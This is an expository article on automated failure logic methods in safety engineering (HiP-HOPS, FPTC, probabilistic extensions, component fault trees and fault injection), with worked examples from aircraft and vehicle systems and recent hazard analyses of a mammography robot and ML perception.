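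Pumfrey considered a compromise in which software would store a hidden, detailed model like FPTN's while engineers worked with familiar fault trees and FMEA tables. He thought translating between the two would be difficult without restricting how people used the simpler techniques. Another York project, ASAM, built an integrated toolkit of this kind. It began with several complex, tightly defined models, but the developers gradually relaxed or abandoned them. In the released version, most of the safety analyses used a much simpler model of conditions and the relationships between them.

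## Later methods that automate failure propagation

With FPTN, analysts had to combine the components' equations by hand, and do it again whenever the design changed. Two later methods automated that work. HiP-HOPS works backward from a system failure to its causes, and FPTC works forward from a component failure to its effects.

### HiP-HOPS: fault trees from an annotated design

Yiannis Papadopoulos developed HiP-HOPS (Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies) with McDermid at York. It came out of the same research project as FPTN. Engineers start with a model of the design, often one they have already drawn in Simulink, a program for modelling control systems. They then record how each component's outputs can fail. Kabir, Papadopoulos and colleagues give a minimal example in *A model-based extension to HiP-HOPS for dynamic fault propagation studies*, in which a component's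 output is missing if the component itself fails or if its input is missing.

For a car's speed sensor and automatic gearbox, the annotations might look like this:

| Component | Output failure | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| Speed sensor | No pulses | Sensor dead OR wire broken |
| Control unit | Speed reads zero | Control unit fault OR no pulses |
| Gearbox controller | Gear too low | Controller fault OR speed reads zero |

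The software starts with "gear too low" and follows the connections in the design backward. It replaces "speed reads zero" with the causes listed for the control unit, then replaces "no pulses" with the causes listed for the sensor. The resulting fault tree has four minimal cut sets, one each for a single fault in the controller, the control unit, the sensor and the wire.

If the designers then make the controller check the speed against the engine load, an engineer changes only the last row, to "controller fault OR (speed reads zero AND check failed)", and runs the software again. A controller fault still causes the wrong gear by itself, but each of the other three faults now does so only if the check also fails.

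The software also produces an FMEA table and, if engineers supply failure rates, estimates how likely each system failure is. Lisagor explains that the analysis is very fast because the annotations already amount to tiny fault trees, which the software only has to join.

HiP-HOPS borrowed FPTN's idea of describing each component's failures separately and SHARD's types of deviation, such as omission and commission. The original version began with an extended functional failure analysis. Engineers linked each function to the components that carried it out, so they could trace a hazard from a function down to a component.

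This convenience limits the failures HiP-HOPS can model, because a failure must follow a flow in the design, in the direction the designers drew it, which FPTN does not require. For example, HiP-HOPS can't model a short circuit in a motor that takes down its power supply, since the design shows power flowing only towards the motor.

Functional Failure Identification and Propagation, another early-stage method, had the same problem as HiP-HOPS because it originally traced failures along the intended flows. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes how this approach can miss failures in a power grid. When one substation shuts down, its load shifts to neighbours that engineers designed to operate independently, and they fail as well. Researchers later extended the method to include such unintended paths.

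### Systems that change how they work

Many aircraft systems switch components on and off between phases of flight, or reconfigure after a fault, so the same behaviour can be correct in one mode and dangerous in another. For example, a pump that delivers no fuel has failed only if it is supposed to be running.

Lisagor tested how much this matters on an aircraft wheel brake that safety researchers often use as a benchmark. To describe the brake using only the features that FPTN, FPTC and most versions of HiP-HOPS provide, Lisagor had to remove the valve that selects between two hydraulic supplies, reduce the control unit to one channel and assume that a connector could never fail. Lisagor called the simplified system "grossly inadequate".

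Kabir and colleagues later added modes to HiP-HOPS. Engineers draw a chart of the system's modes and describe each component's failures separately for each "critical" mode. A mode is critical if any further component failure in it brings down the system. For each critical mode, the software builds one fault tree for how the system entered the mode and another for how it fails from there. It joins the two trees with a gate that requires the system to enter the mode before the failure occurs.

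They demonstrated the extension on the fuel system of a twin-engine aircraft. The extension covers only mode changes caused by component failures. They left planned changes, such as those between take-off and cruise, to future work. They also assumed that nobody repairs a component during operation, which guarantees that the chart has no loops.

### FPTC: repeating the analysis until nothing changes

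Wallace's Failure Propagation and Transformation Calculus (FPTC), published in 2005, replaces FPTN's equations with short rules. Each rule gives a combination of failures at a component's inputs and the failure that results at its output. If a component has two inputs, and each can be normal or fail in five ways, there are 36 combinations to cover. Wallace kept the list short with three symbols:

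- An underscore matches anything, including a normal input.
- An asterisk means that the input is normal.
- A letter such as *f* carries whatever arrives at an input through to the output.

In an invented example, two programs form a loop. An estimator uses a speed reading and the latest motor command to estimate the machine's state. A controller uses the estimate to calculate the next command, which goes to the motor and back to the estimator.

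The estimator has two rules, with the reading first and the command second:

(omission, _) → value

(*, f) → f

If the reading is missing, the estimator reuses an old one, so the estimate has the wrong value regardless of the command. If the reading is normal, any problem with the command carries through to the estimate.

The controller also has two rules:

value → late

late → late

It rejects an implausible estimate and recalculates, which delays the command. A late estimate delays the command too. Normal inputs give normal outputs.

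Now suppose the sensor sometimes sends no reading. The software lists what each connection can carry, applies the rules, adds any new failures to the lists and repeats:

| Pass | Reading | Estimate | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Normal, omission | Normal | Normal |
| 1 | Normal, omission | Normal, value | Normal, late |
| 2 | Normal, omission | Normal, value, late | Normal, late |
| 3 | No change | No change | No change |

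The late estimate appears only in the second pass, after the late command has travelled round the loop. A reading missed in one cycle can therefore delay the estimate in the next, even if the sensor has recovered by then. The passes eventually stop because the lists only grow and the number of failure types is finite.

Building a fault tree for the late command is harder because one of its causes leads back to it. A late estimate can make the command late, but the estimate is late because of a late command. Software that only follows the connections backward would loop forever. An engineer can see that "the command is late because the command was late" adds nothing and delete the branch, but software needs a rule for when deleting it is safe.

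Sharvia and colleagues explain that engineers attach FPTC's rules to the same architectural model they use to develop the code, so the analysis keeps up with design changes better than an FPTN diagram does. The model also records which processor runs each program, so analysts can see how a faulty processor affects every program on it. However, FPTC assumes that all programs and connections are known in advance and that none are added or removed while the system is running.

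Its main drawback, according to Sharvia and colleagues, is that analysts must run it separately for each starting failure or combination of failures. A system with 50 possible component faults has 1,225 pairs of faults and 19,600 groups of three. A single fault tree covers all the combinations that lead to its top event.

### Loops that settle on the wrong answer

Repeated passes always reach an answer, but in some loops it is the wrong one. Lisagor came across such loops while reviewing an aircraft's fuel system, and then chose an aircraft electrical system as a case study partly because it contained them too. Each side of the electrical system has its own generators and can also draw power from the other side. A simplified version with one generator on each side has two equations:

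no power on left = left generator failed AND no power on right

no power on right = right generator failed AND no power on left

If both generators fail, the whole aircraft should lose power. But the analysis starts by assuming that both sides have power, and each side stays live because the other appears to have power. Nothing changes, so the analysis stops and reports that both sides are working, even though neither has a source of electricity.

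The equations hold whether both sides are live or both are dead, so they cannot by themselves determine which is the case. Lisagor's solution was to add a momentary loss of power in both directions whenever a generator fails. Power then returns to the side whose generator still works, and from there to the other side, but neither side recovers if both generators are dead.

Lisagor admits that this momentary loss has no counterpart in the real aircraft, and that engineers cannot work it out by looking at one component at a time. The problem is also most likely to appear in early models, which show the physical layout but not yet the rules for switching between supplies. A failure logic model should be most useful at that stage. Ordinary control loops, like the one between the estimator and the controller, cause much less trouble.

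### Adding probabilities

FPTC shows which failures can reach an output but not how often they will. In 2009, Ge, Paige and McDermid published a probabilistic version, Failure Propagation and Transformation Analysis (FPTA). It translates the model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of outcomes in systems whose behaviour involves chance. In a 2010 follow-up, *Analysing System Failure Behaviours with PRISM*, they explained that earlier methods for building up an analysis from components could not handle such systems.

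With probabilities, an engineer can describe protection that works only some of the time, which FPTN's "handled by" statement does not allow. Suppose that one sensor reading in 1,000 is wrong, and that a program checks the readings and rejects 95% of the wrong ones. FPTC would list both a missing reading and a wrong reading as possible results. Adding probabilities would show that a wrong reading gets through about once in 20,000 readings, while the check discards about 19 in 20,000.

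Ge, Paige and McDermid demonstrated the 2009 method on a single small application, which gives little evidence of how it would perform on a full-size aircraft or car. The calculation also requires a probability for every rule that involves chance, but software design errors have no obvious failure rate.

Other researchers made Wallace's FPTC easier to use with existing designs. In *FPTC* (2009), Paige, Rose and colleagues built the analysis into Epsilon, a set of tools for processing design models, so that engineers could apply it to several modelling languages. CHESS-FPTC, an analysis tool for component-based systems, displays its results on the designer's original model. In 2014, Gallina and Punnekkat extended FPTC to more kinds of failure, including interference between components and failures that do not last.

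### Component fault trees and AADL

Component fault trees closely resemble HiP-HOPS. Kaiser, Liggesmeyer and Mäckel introduced them in 2003 to divide large fault trees by system component. Each component has its own fragment of the tree, with connection points for causes from elsewhere and failures it passes on. Engineers can store the fragments in a library and reuse them. A cause that affects several components, such as the failure of a shared power supply, appears only once.

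Lisagor excludes component fault trees from failure logic modelling because the notation does not define what passes between two fragments. A connection can carry any event the engineer chooses, whereas in FPTN or HiP-HOPS it carries a deviation from what the designers intended, such as a late reading. Sharvia and colleagues, though, put them in the same family as FPTN and HiP-HOPS. Grunske and Kaiser combined component fault trees with FPTN.

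Engineers can also record failures in a general design language. One example is the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), which is used in aerospace and has an annex for describing errors. Tools can turn these error models into fault trees, and Epsilon can translate AADL designs for FPTC.

### Injecting faults into the design itself

HiP-HOPS and FPTC both depend on engineers describing failures correctly. If someone changes the control software but forgets to update the annotations, the resulting fault tree will describe the old system. Fault injection avoids this by putting failures into the working model of the design.

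Two European research projects, ESACS and ISAAC, developed the best-known version. An engineer inserts a switchable fault into a connection in the model. When switched on, the fault alters the data passing through the connection, for example by replacing every speed reading with zero. The engineer then writes a safety requirement, such as "the gearbox never selects first gear at motorway speed", and a model checker searches the model's possible behaviour for violations.

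Most model checkers stop at the first violation they find. Safety engineers already expect enough simultaneous faults to defeat the design, so one example is of little use. The projects therefore adapted the checkers to find all the minimal cut sets.

Running the same search with every fault switched off tests whether the design is safe when nothing has broken. Analysts usually assume this when they build a failure logic model. Güdemann and Ortmeier (2010), in *Probabilistic Model-Based Safety Analysis*, also argue that modelling the whole system, with its software, hardware and surroundings, gives more precise results than traditional methods.

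That precision requires a detailed design, which engineers often do not have until changes have become expensive. The search can find only the effects of faults that somebody thought to insert, and each fault has to be specific. For example, an engineer using HiP-HOPS can write "late", but a fault injection model needs a delay of a particular number of time steps. As in HiP-HOPS, failures can travel only along connections in the design model. Models of real industrial systems may also be too complex for the checkers, especially if they include real-time behaviour or non-linear arithmetic.

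Some engineers build a simpler model just for the safety analysis. This makes the search manageable, but the model is no longer guaranteed to match the design. As another compromise, Joshi and Heimdahl kept the design model and added a second layer of connections for failures that spread in unintended ways.

Lisagor also objects that safety engineers who add faults to the designers' model instead of building their own lose a fresh look at the system and are more likely to share the designers' blind spots. Lisagor suggests using fault injection later in a project to check results from other methods, and expects different approaches to suit different stages. But Lisagor did not compare the approaches on the same system, and left a systematic comparison to future research.

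### How much the software can do

Judging by Lisagor's own models, automation saves less work than its advocates had hoped. Some analyses produced hundreds or even thousands of minimal cut sets, too many to review. An engineer drawing a fault tree by hand can leave out details that hardly affect the event in question, but an automated model needs enough detail for every event it will be used to analyse. Lisagor's solution was to start with a rough model, add detail in stages and have software pick out only the cut sets that revealed something new.

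Reusing components was also difficult. The aircraft's electrical system contained many identical switches and circuit breakers, but Lisagor had to model almost every one separately. In an emergency, the system cuts power to non-essential equipment to protect the last generator, so a dead circuit breaker might be a failure or intended behaviour, depending on its location.

Combining models revealed dependencies that the separate models could not. In one case study, two programs in a braking system shared a processor, and each had to release the processor before the other could run. Their failures looked independent until Lisagor combined the brake model with a model of the aircraft's computers. Lisagor had set up the example to contain this link, so it shows that the technique can represent such a problem but does not show how often it would find one in practice.

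Lisagor concluded that fully automatic safety analysis based on failure logic models "is not attainable". Software can combine the descriptions of components, but engineers still have to decide what each component should do and how it might fail.

### SHARD's guide words in current research

SHARD is still in use at York. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies it to MammoBot, an experimental two-armed robot that supports patients during breast X-rays. Some patients cannot stay in the necessary positions by themselves, and radiographers cannot hold them in place because of the radiation.

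The researchers kept all five guide words but applied them to the robot's services to the patient as well as its data. "Commission" can mean that the robot moves without a command, "early" that it moves before the patient is ready, and "value" that it pushes too hard. They combined SHARD with Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson's method for finding unsafe control actions, and used STPA to study how people interact with the robot.

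Many of the hazards the team found came from mistimed actions or from people misunderstanding what the robot was doing, rather than from a broken component. The team responded with requirements that make safety depend less on patients and staff getting the timing right. MammoBot is still a prototype, so the study cannot show whether the analysis found the hazards that would matter in a hospital.

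McDermid has also continued to work with guide words, though starting from HAZOP. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) adapts HAZOP to cameras and machine learning in self-driving vehicles. For instance, if a car brakes for an obstacle that is not there, the car behind may hit it, so engineers need to limit how often the vision system detects objects that do not exist. Machine learning makes this analysis harder because developers do not specify exactly what the system should do in each situation. The system learns from examples, so analysts have to work out for themselves what counts as a deviation.
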